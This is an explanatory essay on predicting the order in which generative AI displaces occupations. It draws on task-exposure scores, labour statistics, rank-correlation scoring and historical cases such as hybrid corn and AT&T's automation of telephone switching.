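# Predicting which occupations generative AI displaces first, using the record of past automation

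## How a new technology comes to displace an occupation

Technological displacement is a fall in an occupation's paid work caused by a new machine or program. Economists have long studied it in factories and offices. Generative AI, which produces text, images, speech or code on request, has raised the subject again for translators, illustrators, customer service agents and many others. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, forecasters have mostly ranked occupations by how much of their work AI could do. For a job to disappear, employers must also want the machine, fit it into their work and end up needing fewer people. Earlier automation offers a good deal of evidence on how those later steps happen and in which workplaces they happen fastest.

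### From a capable machine to a lost job

A task is one unit of work within an occupation, such as answering a billing query. US researchers take their task lists from O\*NET, a government database. An exposure score estimates the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or greatly speed up, whether or not anyone uses it for them. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the most cited set of scores records what a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, could technically do in early 2023. Adoption is the use of the technology in production by an employer, a worker or a client. Displacement is the fall in paid work that the technology causes, relative to what would otherwise have happened. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) uses "task displacement" in a weaker sense, to mean that a European worker reported losing some tasks to technology.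 Such a worker may still have the same job and hours.

These terms describe steps in a sequence. A machine can do a task, someone finds it worth using, and each unit of output then takes less labour. Paid work in the occupation may or may not fall as a result.

In a hypothetical online shop, ten support agents spend half their time on billing and delivery queries. A chatbot can answer these queries, so the team's exposure is 50 per cent. The agents spend the other half on damaged goods, disputed refunds and angry customers. If the chatbot misread invoices too often to be trusted with them, the process of displacement would stop at this stage.

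Even if a chatbot reads customers' messages well, the shop still has to connect it to the order system, write rules for refunds and test the answers. The shop pays this integration cost once. Customer service representatives in the United States earned an average of $46,590 a year in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). If the chatbot freed the time of three agents, their wages would come to about $140,000 a year. A manager with a ten-person team could reasonably turn down the chatbot if integration cost $500,000. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) lists similar obstacles, including redesigning workflows and managing errors, and adds that automation may cost more than continuing to employ people.

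The gap between possible and actual use is large. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, compared theoretical exposure with what people use Claude for at work. In computing and mathematical occupations, language models could in theory speed up 94 per cent of tasks, while Claude's observed use covered 33 per cent. People use other models too, so the true gap must be smaller. Anthropic never observed Claude authorising drug refills, although the theoretical scores count that task as fully exposed.

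Once the shop adopts the chatbot, it resolves three fifths of the billing and delivery queries, which frees 30 per cent of the team's hours. Agents then spend 10 per cent of the team's original hours checking the chatbot's answers and placating customers who were misled. The net saving is 20 per cent, so eight agents can handle the old volume of queries instead of ten. If this extra work had taken 30 per cent, adopting the chatbot would have saved no labour.

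What happens to the other two agents depends on volume. Customers who get quick answers may write in more often. If s is the fall in labour per query and g is the growth in queries, then

labour needed afterwards ÷ labour needed before = (1 − s) × (1 + g)

With s = 0.20 and no growth in queries, the team shrinks from ten to eight. If queries grow by 25 per cent, the ratio is 0.80 × 1.25 = 1, and all ten stay. In a market where customers pay for the output, this growth depends on demand elasticity, the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one per cent. Imas argues in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that even fully automating a task can lead to more hiring or to layoffs, depending on that elasticity and on how many tasks make up the job.

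### The order of losses and the total

Forecasting the order of displacement means ranking occupations by the share of their work they will lose by a given date. This is much easier than forecasting the total number of jobs lost, which depends on the pace of AI progress, the state of the economy and the number of new jobs that appear elsewhere. Much of the effect of these factors is in the same direction for all occupations, so it has little influence on the ranking. If a forecaster predicts falls of 10, 20 and 40 per cent in three occupations, and the actual falls are 1, 2 and 4 per cent, the forecast total is ten times too high but the order is correct.

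Past forecasts of total job losses have done badly. Anthropic cites a well-known estimate that offshoring threatened about a quarter of US jobs; a decade later, most of those jobs had kept growing at a healthy rate. This result doesn't show whether the jobs rated most vulnerable did worse than the others, which is all that a forecast of the order of displacement has to get right. Such a forecast also can't predict the total, since its ranking could be perfect even if almost no jobs were lost.

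Exposure alone gives a poor ranking because it covers only the start of the chain. Four other predictors, meaning features that a forecaster can measure in advance, come from the history of automation:

- Labour cost: a machine that saves an hour of expensive work repays its integration cost sooner than one that saves an hour of cheap work.
- Type of employer: a large firm can spread the integration cost over many workers, while a small client may avoid it altogether by not renewing a freelancer's contract.
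- Technology intensity, or how much an employer already used and spent on digital or automated equipment: new software is easier to add where the work already runs through software.
- Regulation: licences, liability rules and union contracts can keep a person in a job that a machine could do.

Legal requirements can be a strong barrier to displacement. Court reporters rank in the top five on some measures of exposure to AI, according to *The AI jobs transition framework*, a report for OpenAI (Richmond, 2026). But in most jurisdictions the law still requires a human to certify each transcript.

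### What to count as lost work

Suppose demand at the shop stays flat and the manager needs a fifth less labour. She could dismiss two people, wait for two to leave and not replace them, cut everyone's week by a fifth, or keep her staff and drop the freelancers who cover weekends. These options may save the same amount of labour, but each would show up in a different statistic.

Headcount is the obvious measure of displacement, and the main US source for it is the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics survey, which covers about 830 occupations. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics May 2025 Survey Methods* describes the survey's limits. It excludes the self-employed, which is a serious gap for translators or illustrators. It counts full-time and part-time jobs alike, so a cut in weekly hours would not show up. Its wage figures exclude overtime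 pay, so if an employer responds to AI by ending overtime, neither the job count nor the wage figure changes.

The survey is also slow to show change. Each estimate pools six rounds of answers over three years, so the May 2025 figures still include answers from November 2022, for a pay period before ChatGPT was released. If an occupation shrank steadily from 100 to 80 across those six rounds, and each round counted equally, the pooled figure would be 90, showing only half of the fall. In *Longitudinal data from the Occupational Employment Statistics survey*, published in the Bureau's own journal, Dey and Handwerker (2016) say that the published estimates are not designed for comparisons over time. California's employment agency, the EDD, also discourages such comparisons in its guide *OEWS Wages*. People still make them because there is little other data for many occupations.

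The Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of households, includes the self-employed and asks about hours. Data on hours can reveal changes that headcounts miss. Lund and colleagues describe work by Dominski and Lee in which a 10-point rise in an occupation's exposure was associated with 0.31 fewer hours a week at the main job. But the survey's sample is small. Each respondent now represents about 3,500 people, according to a Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) report to Congress on plans to modernise the survey. The estimate for an occupation of 50,000 people therefore rests on about 14 respondents, and if two of them leave the occupation, its measured employment falls by about 14 per cent. The series also has no data for October 2025. The Bureau's *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Current Population Survey* confirms that none were collected that month.

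Payroll records are available sooner and cover far more workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month through June 2026 at firms that use the payroll company ADP. The sample includes only full-time employees and leans towards larger firms, so it misses freelancers and most very small employers. It does allow comparison by age, and the results for young workers differ from those for the whole workforce. Among workers of all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 per cent from November 2022, against about 6 per cent for the whole sample. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three.

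That gap among the young came from reduced hiring. Departures did not rise and base pay did not show the adjustment, so data on layoffs and wages in those occupations would have shown almost no change. Average pay can also mislead, because it can rise when an employer stops hiring juniors. Unemployment figures can miss the effect too, because a graduate who never gets a first job has no previous occupation to report and so may never be counted as an unemployed member of one. Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers, but young people were 14 per cent less likely to start a job in such occupations than in 2022, a result that only just reached statistical significance.

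Job postings respond earlier than headcount, because an employer can stop advertising long before its staff shrinks. But postings are an imperfect measure of hiring, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite evidence that generative AI leads employers to post more openings with less intention of filling them. A review from Brookings, a US think tank, also reports that postings in exposed occupations began to decline in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, so ChatGPT cannot have started that decline.

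Freelance contracts are even quicker to end. Ramp (2026), a company that handles business spending, attributes this to clients owing freelancers no severance and to freelance work often coming as a well-defined task, such as one blog post or one logo. Among the firms it tracks, the share of spending on freelance marketplaces fell from 0.66 per cent in late 2021 to 0.14 per cent in the third quarter of 2025. AI cannot account for all of that decline, since the period begins a year before ChatGPT's release. A comparison within one marketplace is more useful. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) reports that Upwork postings for content writing fell over two years at more than twice the rate of postings overall. Even there, a client who stopped posting could be drafting with ChatGPT or could have found a writer elsewhere.

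The choice between these measures can reverse a ranking. Here are two invented occupations that each begin with 100,000 workers.

| | Copy editors | Claims clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 40,000 → 39,000 (−2.5%) | 95,000 → 85,500 (−10%) |
| Freelancers | 60,000 → 42,000 (−30%) | 5,000 → 4,500 (−10%) |
| All paid work | 100,000 → 81,000 (−19%) | 100,000 → 90,000 (−10%) |

Clerks rank first by a wide margin in a survey of employers, but a count of all paid work has copy editors first by a slightly wider margin.

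Forecasters therefore have to choose which outcome to measure before they look at any results. The sensible choice is the change in paid work since November 2022, relative to comparable occupations. Paid work includes both employment and freelancing, measured in hours where the data allow and in headcount otherwise. If the employee and freelance figures differ, forecasters should weight each by its share of the occupation, as in the table. Vacancies and freelance demand are early signs of change, but they are too weak to determine a ranking alone.

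The relative change is a ratio of two ratios:

relative change = (occupation now ÷ occupation in November 2022) ÷ (comparison group now ÷ comparison group in November 2022) − 1

For the young workers above, this gives 0.89 ÷ 1.10 − 1 = −0.19, so employment in the exposed occupations was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others.

A good comparison group for workers exposed to AI has similar pay, schooling and sensitivity to recessions, but does work that AI can do little of. In the ADP data, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell about 18 percentage points behind the least exposed fifth. The gap was about 9 points once Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for the share of college graduates in each occupation. Such a gap does not by itself prove that AI caused it, since interest rates or pandemic over-hiring could also have hit some occupations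 harder.

### Scoring a predicted order

With the outcome fixed, a forecast is a list of occupations from largest expected fall to smallest, and the result is another list. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well they agree. For each occupation, take the difference d between its predicted and its actual rank, square it, and add up the squares. With n occupations and no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

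Spearman's ρ is 1 when the predicted and actual orders are identical and −1 when they are exactly reversed, while random guessing averages 0. Suppose a forecaster ranks telemarketers first, proofreaders second, bookkeepers third and receptionists fourth, but proofreaders lose the most work and telemarketers come second, with the other two as predicted. The predicted and actual ranks differ by 1 for two occupations and by 0 for the other two, so the squared differences sum to 2 and ρ = 1 − 12 ÷ 60 = 0.8. If telemarketers and receptionists had traded places instead, the squares would sum to 18 and ρ would be −0.8. Squaring makes one large mistake count far more than several small ones, which suits a forecast of which occupations are displaced first.

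The score ignores the size of the falls, so two occupations half a point apart count as much as two that are 30 points apart. If the data cannot show which of two occupations fell further, both should get the average of their ranks, and the score is then the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks instead of the shortcut above. High scores are also more likely to occur by chance on short lists. Four occupations can be ranked in 24 orders, 4 of which score 0.8 or better, so a random order has a one in six chance of scoring that well. Six occupations can be ranked in 720 orders, of which 21, or about 3 per cent, score at least 0.83.

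## Starting from task-exposure scores

According to Lund and colleagues, the exposure scores in *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) have become a central input to the debate over the future of work. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI.

### How to build a score

The raw material is 19,265 task descriptions from O\*NET, spread over 1,016 occupations. Raters judged whether a language model could cut the time a person needs for a task by at least half without making the result worse. (The result is no worse if whoever receives it would not notice or care that a model had helped.) Each task then gets one of three labels:

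- E0, no exposure: the model saves little or no time, or lowers the quality.
- E1, direct exposure: a general chatbot such as ChatGPT can halve the time.
- E2, exposure only with added software: the chatbot alone cannot halve the time, but a program built on top of it could. Image generators count here too.

The software behind an E2 label doesn't have to exist yet, so someone has to decide how much credit a task deserves for a speed-up that nobody can buy. If w is that credit, between 0 and 1, then

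exposure score = (E1 tasks + w × E2 tasks) ÷ all tasks

Eloundou and colleagues publish the score with w set at 0, ½ and 1. For example, a hypothetical occupation might have ten tasks, of which four are E1, four are E2 and two are E0. It scores 4 ÷ 10 = 0.4 with no credit for unbuilt software (w = 0), (4 + 2) ÷ 10 = 0.6 with half credit (w = ½), and (4 + 4) ÷ 10 = 0.8 with full credit (w = 1). A journalist could therefore correctly report this job as 40 or 80 per cent exposed, depending on the choice of w.

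Neither figure measures the share of labour that AI would save. If all ten tasks take equally long and a chatbot exactly halves the time for the four directly exposed ones, it frees 20 per cent of the hours.

The scores also depend on how tasks are weighted. Eloundou and colleagues give "core" tasks in O\*NET twice the weight of supplemental ones. If the four direct tasks were supplemental and the other six core, the three scores would drop to 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. Some later indices weight tasks by the time workers spend on them.

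Across the US economy, the choice of w, the credit given for exposure through software, affects the results more than almost anything else. By the human ratings, 2.3 per cent of occupations have at least half of their tasks exposed if only direct exposure counts. The figure rises to 21.6 per cent with half credit for software and 47.3 per cent with full credit.

The human raters knew language models well, since many had reviewed model answers for OpenAI, but they didn't work in most of the occupations they were judging. GPT-4 also rated the tasks. The two sets of ratings agreed on direct exposure for about 81 per cent of tasks. Humans and GPT-4 each gave that label to only about 15 per cent of tasks, though, so labelling tasks at random at that rate would produce about 75 per cent agreement. The correlation between the two sets was 0.22 for direct exposure and 0.59 for the half-credit version.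 The match is closer for whole occupations, where some of the errors on single tasks cancel out.

### Patents and chat logs

Exposure can also be measured with patents instead of ratings. Eloundou and colleagues cite a 2020 paper in which Michael Webb matched the text of patents to descriptions of workers' tasks. A job scores high if its tasks resemble things inventors have been patenting. A patent shows that someone thought an invention worth protecting, but it doesn't show that the invention works or that anyone bought it.

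A newer family of measures starts from what people actually ask chatbots to do. Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, used about 200,000 US conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from January to September 2024. GPT-4o sorted them into 332 work activities, such as responding to customer inquiries. An activity counts as covered if it makes up at least 0.05 per cent of use. The score for an occupation is then

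applicability = sum over covered activities of (importance × completion rate × scope share)

The completion rate is the share of conversations in which Copilot finished what the user wanted. The scope share is the proportion in which it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, lists these components by occupation. For interpreters and translators, coverage is 0.98, completion is 0.86 and scope is 0.57. Multiplying them gives 0.48, close to the published score of 0.49, which Tomlinson and colleagues calculated activity by activity.

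Anthropic's measure of observed exposure counts a task if Claude's logs contain enough work-related use of it and Eloundou and colleagues rated it E1 or E2. Fully automated use gets full weight and use as an assistant gets half. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by the time spent on each. Computer programmers score highest, at 75 per cent, followed by customer service representatives. About 30 per cent of workers, including cooks and bartenders, are in occupations that score zero.

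Because of the second condition, no amount of use can raise the score of a task rated E0 in 2023. This discards little, since such tasks account for only 3 per cent of Claude use, but it means the measure is not an independent check on the 2023 ratings. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026), which uses a hybrid score in a supplementary analysis, likewise notes that the score cannot serve as independent evidence of adoption because it is partly based on theoretical exposure.

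Observed use appears to add some information to the 2023 ratings. For every 10-point increase in observed exposure, the US government's projection of an occupation's growth to 2034 is 0.6 percentage points lower, while the 2023 ratings alone show no such link. But the relationship is slight, and this only compares one forecast with another.

### What the official US categories are for

On 27 August 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) published its own classification, which sorts occupations into low, moderate, high and very high exposure. BLS's *Employment Projections* (2026) introduced it alongside the job projections for 2025–35. It is meant to help people compare occupations when making career decisions. California EDD's *EDD Issues Statement on New U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistic AI-Exposure Categories* describes a plan to combine such measures with the state's employment data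 and monitor changes in the labour market.

BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* uses three theoretical measures of exposure and two based on use. It converts each into percentile ranks, so that an occupation at 0.80 scores higher than 80 per cent of the others. It then takes the median of the theoretical ranks and the median of the usage ranks, and groups occupations by those two numbers with a clustering algorithm. Percentile ranks discard the absolute level of exposure, so if AI became able to do twice as much in every occupation, no occupation would change category. That loss is acceptable when forecasting the order in which occupations are displaced, but it means the categories can't be used to forecast total displacement.

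The five sources also provide less evidence than their number implies, because three of them depend on the same 2023 rubric. One is the Eloundou ratings, another applies the same rubric with an older OpenAI model as the rater, and Anthropic's measure uses the Eloundou ratings as a filter. An error in the rubric could therefore affect all three.

BLS states explicitly that the categories do not forecast employment or wages, estimate the probability that anyone will adopt AI, or distinguish AI that replaces workers from AI that helps them.

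### Why the measures disagree

The best evidence on this comes from *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026), which presents an index designed to be re-run. Seven openly available models rated all 18,796 occupation-task pairs in a recent version of O\*NET. In the main versions of the index, each model also received recent news and research about the task and had to break the task into steps before choosing a label. One version averages the seven models equally, and another weights them to fit observed use of Claude, which in practice gives half the weight to the most conservative model.

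The table shows how many US workers, in millions, are in occupations that score above 0.5, depending on how much credit is given for software that does not exist yet.

| Credit for unbuilt software | 2023 ratings by GPT-4 | 2026 index, equal weights | 2026 index, fitted to Claude use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| Half | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| Full | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

The newer index can show more or fewer exposed workers than the old one, depending on w. Six of the seven 2026 models rated tasks as directly exposed more often than GPT-4 did. But GPT-4 put 41 per cent of tasks in the classes that count as exposed only if someone builds added software or image tools, while the newer models put between 12 and 24 per cent there.

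Mouchel and colleagues conclude that no data can settle how much credit to give E2 tasks, because the answer depends on what the index is for. That seems right for a general index of exposure, but less convincing for a forecast with a date. A forecaster can use the history of earlier software to estimate how likely it is that someone will build and sell the software by then. If a quarter of the E2 tasks are likely to have working software by the forecast date, w should be about 0.25, and the ten-task occupation above scores 0.5.

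For forecasting the order of displacement, the disagreement is smaller than it looks in the table. With half or full credit for software, the rank correlation between the 2023 ratings and the fitted index is 0.92, so they put occupations in nearly the same order. With no credit, it falls to 0.54. Even at half credit, some occupations move a lot. Court reporters drop from 0.96 to 0.21 and general paediatricians from 0.48 to 0.05, while paralegals rise from 0.53 to 0.86. A ranking of a handful of occupations could easily include one of these, and one such error can ruin it.

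The choice of rating model also affects the scores. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) used three models to rate how well tasks suit reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from a reward. Among the tasks that each rated as physically feasible for AI, one model's scores averaged 59.6 and the other two models' averaged about 52. The resulting index had broadly the same relationship with other exposure measures whichever model did the rating, so here too the choice changed the level of the scores more than their order.

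Measures based on use have a separate problem because chatbot users are not a cross-section of the workforce. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) reports that computing and mathematical occupations account for 32 per cent of consumer conversations with Claude and 52 per cent of business use, but only 3.4 per cent of US employment. Food preparation workers make up 8.8 per cent of employment and 0.7 per cent of conversations. A score that gives weight to platform use therefore reflects both how useful AI is for an occupation's tasks and whether people in that occupation use that platform.

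Yin and Ogut estimated the relationship between exposure and employment after 2022 ten times, using the same method, workers and task ratings but different sources of conversation data. The size of the estimate varied by a factor of up to 1.9 depending on the platform. Replacing Claude's consumer chats with its business traffic reversed the sign, changing whether exposed occupations appeared to gain or lose employment relative to others. When they reweighted the conversations to match the actual workforce, the Claude estimate shrank by 93 per cent and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The Copilot estimate, which came from users more like the workforce as a whole, shrank by 42 per cent and remained significant.

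These figures may overstate the problem for the published scores. Yin and Ogut's versions depend on each occupation's share of conversations, whereas Tomlinson and colleagues count every activity above a minimum level of use equally. Anthropic also applies a minimum. A minimum should reduce the bias but can't remove it, because tasks from an occupation that rarely uses the chatbot are less likely to reach that minimum.

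### How ratings age

A task's exposure rating is relative to a particular generation of AI. Eloundou and colleagues had in mind ChatGPT as it was in early 2023. Mouchel and colleagues rate exposure assuming a system that can plan, browse the web and work in ordinary office software through the worker's own account. Their earlier paper, *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026), kept the old classes for comparability but rewrote their definitions for such systems.

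As models improve, chatbots can do tasks by themselves that once needed special software. If this happens to two of the four E2 tasks in the ten-task occupation, the score with no credit for software rises from 0.4 to 0.6, and the half-credit score rises from 0.6 to 0.7. The full-credit score stays at 0.8 because it already counted those tasks in full. Scores with a low w therefore go out of date faster. All three scores rise if a model learns to do one of the two tasks that were out of reach.

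Because AI has progressed unevenly, an old ranking of occupations by exposure can become outdated. Image generation is one example. The 2023 rubric treated it as added software, and BLS notes that most of its five sources focus on language and leave out image and video generation. An illustrator's score from those sources may therefore be a poor measure of exposure to the tools that compete with illustrators.

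Scores based on use also become outdated. Over the nine months of the Copilot study, the number of activities that made up three quarters of what users wanted rose from 20 to 28, and the applicability scores rose too. Tomlinson and colleagues think the likely cause is a change in who used Copilot, so part of the rise may not be due to better models. Their data are from 2024, and they say models have improved dramatically since.

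Old ratings still have one good use, in backtests. A backtest may use only what people knew at the time, so the right ratings for a forecast dated to early 2023 are those that reflect the AI of early 2023.

### The record of exposure scores as forecasts

The most famous scores of this type date from 2013, nine years before ChatGPT. Two Oxford researchers, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, estimated the probability that computers could take over each of 702 US occupations. They labelled some of the occupations by hand and used a machine-learning model to extend the pattern to the rest. About 47 per cent of US jobs were in occupations with a probability above 0.7. Frey and Osborne expected work to be harder to automate if it required handling objects in cluttered surroundings, creativity or social skill, so writers got a probability of 0.04 and telemarketers 0.99.

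Broady and colleagues compared these probabilities with changes in employment from 2019 to 2024 in 70 occupations, drawn from those with the highest and lowest Copilot scores.

| Frey and Osborne's probability | Occupations | Average change in employment | Worst and best |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (0.7 or more) | 36 | −3% | Telemarketers −51%, models +131% |
| Moderate (0.3 to 0.7) | 18 | −6% | Production helpers −45%, financial advisers +29% |
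| Low (under 0.3) | 16 | +8% | Mathematicians −16%, prosthodontists +55% |

The averages give each occupation equal weight, so the small occupation of fashion and artists' models distorts the top row. Without it, the high group's average fall is about 6 per cent, the same as for the moderate group.

Comparing occupations in pairs is a fairer test of the order. Across all pairs of one high-probability and one low-probability occupation in these tables, the high-probability occupation did worse about two thirds of the time, compared with half expected by chance. Between the high and moderate groups, the scores did no better than chance. Frey and Osborne's scores therefore had some value for telling the safest occupations from the rest, but none for ordering the occupations at risk, which is what a forecast of who goes first most needs.

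Even the partial success may owe little to a theory of automation. If employment in some of these occupations had already been shrinking for years, a forecaster could have done as well by extending the trend. Anthropic points out that official US projections of occupational growth have been right about direction but have added little to this kind of extrapolation. Any exposure score should have to predict better than extrapolation does.

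Nobody can tell from employment figures for 2019 to 2024 whether the newer AI scores predict displacement. Over the whole period, employment grew by 4 per cent in the occupations with the highest Copilot scores and fell by about 1 per cent in those with the lowest, the opposite of what displacement would produce. But most of that period came before ChatGPT, and the pandemic hit hands-on work much harder. From 2022 to 2024, employment grew by nearly 6 per cent in the lowest-scoring occupations and about 2 per cent in the highest-scoring ones, but the lowest-scoring occupations were still recovering from a deeper fall. And because the employment survey pools its rounds, about half of the answers behind the 2024 figures date from before ChatGPT's release.

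### What the scores leave out

Exposure scores leave out cost. An hour saved counts the same whether the employer paid $15 or $150 for it, and the closest thing to an integration cost in the formula is the half credit for E2 tasks. (An index based on comparative advantage does include the relative cost of worker and machine.) Scores are also assigned by occupation, not by employer, so a film studio's staff illustrator gets the same score as a freelancer who draws for small blogs, even though the studio and the blogs may adopt image generators years apart.

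Exposure scores also leave out rules and norms. Eloundou and colleagues found that human raters and GPT-4 both tended to have trouble labelling tasks for which a regulation or norm calls for a person's judgement, and tasks where using AI would require several people to change their habits, such as meetings and negotiations. AI might well be able to do both kinds of task. The raters' doubt was about whether people would let it, but the rubric had them record that doubt as a label about capability.

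The scores also don't measure demand, so two occupations can both score 0.6 even if lower prices would bring plenty of extra work to one and none to the other.

All five sources that BLS uses treat an occupation as a set of independent tasks. They leave out the links between tasks, and this omission is the hardest to repair. Eloundou and colleagues concede that their analysis would be largely invalid if most work isn't done this way. An average also hides whether exposure is spread evenly or concentrated in a few tasks. Suppose the ten-task occupation is that of an insurance assessor, and one of the two unexposed tasks is visiting the damaged house. Most of the other eight consist of writing up what the assessor saw there. AI can halve the writing time, but the insurer still needs the assessor because the report depends on the visit. In another occupation that scores 0.6, the two unexposed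 tasks might be greeting visitors and signing for parcels, which a colleague could take over right away.

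## Choosing past technologies to learn from

History can supply some of what exposure scores leave out, but the forecast depends heavily on which past technology the forecaster picks. Iowa farmers switched to a new kind of maize seed within a few years, while the American telephone system took nearly a century to replace its local operators. Forecasts for AI based on these two cases would range from sudden change to decades of delay.

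A good comparison resembles the present case in the things that govern adoption, which may have little to do with how the machine looks. Four matter most:

- Which tasks the technology took over, and how much of the occupation they made up.
- How much someone had to spend before it saved anything.
- Who decided to buy it, and whether that person kept the savings.
- How far other work had to change to make room for it.

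### The diffusion curve

The modern study of adoption began with maize. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, wanted to explain why American farmers took up hybrid seed much earlier in some places than in others. He fitted the same S-shaped curve, called the logistic, to the figures for each state and for smaller districts, so that three numbers could describe each place. In year t,

share adopted = K ÷ (1 + e^(−b × (t − m)))

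where e is about 2.718. K is the ceiling, the share that will ever adopt. The midpoint, m, is the year in which adoption reaches half the ceiling and is growing fastest. The speed is b, and adoption climbs from 12 to 88 per cent of the ceiling in about 4 ÷ b years. (Griliches dated each curve by its "origin", the year in which hybrids reached 10 per cent of the corn acreage, instead of by its midpoint.)

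Here are three invented curves, with adoption in per cent.

| Year | Ceiling 100%, speed 1, midpoint 6 | Ceiling 100%, speed 0.5, midpoint 6 | Ceiling 50%, speed 1, midpoint 5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| 4 | 12 | 27 | 11 |
| 6 | 50 | 50 | 33 |
| 8 | 88 | 73 | 47 |
| 10 | 98 | 88 | 50 |
| 12 | 100 | 95 | 50 |

Up to year 4, nobody could tell the adoption curve that ends at 100 per cent from the one that ends at 50 per cent. We can therefore infer very little about the final level of adoption from early figures, however fast they are rising.

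Profit explained much of the difference between places in how quickly and how widely farmers adopted hybrid corn. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, reports that hybrids yielded 15 to 20 per cent more than ordinary seed almost everywhere. That meant 7.5 to 10 extra bushels an acre on land that yielded 50, but only 3 or 4 on land that yielded 20. Farmers on the richer land switched faster, as did those with more acres of corn. Griliches thought this was partly because people notice a large difference sooner than a small one. The share of acreage eventually planted with hybrids also depended on profit. By 1959 hybrids covered nearly all the corn acreage in most of the Corn Belt, but only 30 to 60 per cent in the dry western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota, where many farmers risked losing money on the seed.

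Seed companies also chose where to sell hybrid corn according to profit. Breeders had to develop separate strains for each locality, and the companies went first to the districts with the most corn. Parts of Iowa reached 10 per cent adoption in 1936 and parts of Alabama only after 1948, largely because good hybrids for the South didn't exist until the mid-1940s. An observer in 1940 could easily have blamed the delay on stubbornness among southern farmers. A forecaster can similarly conclude that an occupation is resistant to AI when nobody has yet built a decent product for it.

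The logistic curve describes adoption without explaining it. Griliches later noted that it treats time as "essentially exogenous", so adoption rises simply because years pass. He also warned in 1960 that better hybrids would shift the ceilings. Shifting ceilings are a serious problem for forecasting AI adoption, since new models arrive every few months and some can do tasks that their predecessors couldn't. Maize is also evidence only about adoption, because hybrid seed replaced other seed rather than anyone's work.

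### Ninety years of telephone switching

Telephone automation directly replaced workers. Early telephone operators connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard, a task known as call switching. By the 1920s AT&T, which ran most of the US network, was the country's largest employer, and operators made up about half of its staff.

*Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) traces how AT&T replaced telephone operators with automatic switches. Almon Strowger invented an automatic switch in 1889. AT&T tried out automatic equipment in the early 1900s and found that it saved little money and gave no better service than operators. Machines took roughly another decade to match people on speed and errors. In 1917 the company began recommending them for large cities, where its engineers expected to need 70 to 80 per cent fewer operators. It installed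 its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919, and converted its last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island in California, in June 1978.

Thirty years passed before AT&T started, and nearly sixty more before it finished. Feigenbaum and Gross give a different main reason for each delay.

Much of the first thirty years of delay came from interdependent tasks, which an employer can't automate without changing other tasks around them. AT&T had built its whole business around having a person at the switchboard. Besides connecting calls, operators timed them, wrote the billing tickets and helped callers who didn't know the number. Callers in big cities asked for an exchange by name, which they couldn't dial until AT&T printed letters beside the digits. The company also had to replace handsets, rewire exchanges, reissue directories and teach the public to dial. Preparing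 each exchange took two or three years, although the changeover itself took only a few minutes.

Feigenbaum and Gross use a small model to show how such links can block a machine that works well. Here it is with invented numbers. Suppose an activity such as billing costs 100 cents per call, including the switching that goes with it. A machine saves 10 cents if it takes over the switching, and another 10 if it takes over the billing as well. The company also saves 15 cents whenever both use the same method, because the two then fit together. The cost per call is

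- both by hand: 100 − 15 = 85 cents
- switching by machine, billing by hand: 100 − 10 = 90 cents
- both by machine: 100 − 20 − 15 = 65 cents

Automating switching alone raises the cost by 5 cents a call, even if the machine is free. Automating everything saves 20 cents a call, but with ten activities linked to switching, the company pays eleven fixed conversion costs instead of one. In general, automating only the shared task loses money if the machine saves less on it than the company gains from doing that task and the linked activities the same way.

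A forecaster using exposure scores in 1917 would have correctly rated call switching as highly automatable. To estimate when it would be automated, the forecaster would also have needed to count the neighbouring activities that the machine would disrupt. Feigenbaum and Gross suggest looking for bottlenecks, since work piles up at tasks that many others depend on.

The sixty-year tail had more to do with market size. A network with N subscribers has N × (N − 1) ÷ 2 possible connections, so 1,000 subscribers make about 500,000 and 10,000 make about 50 million. As those connections multiplied, each operator had to reach more of the switchboard, and calls went through more operators. If a machine saves a fixed amount per possible connection, a city with ten times the subscribers saves about a hundred times as much. Ordinary economies of scale add to this. A machine that paid for itself in Chicago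 could therefore waste money in a small town for decades, until it became cheaper or the town grew.

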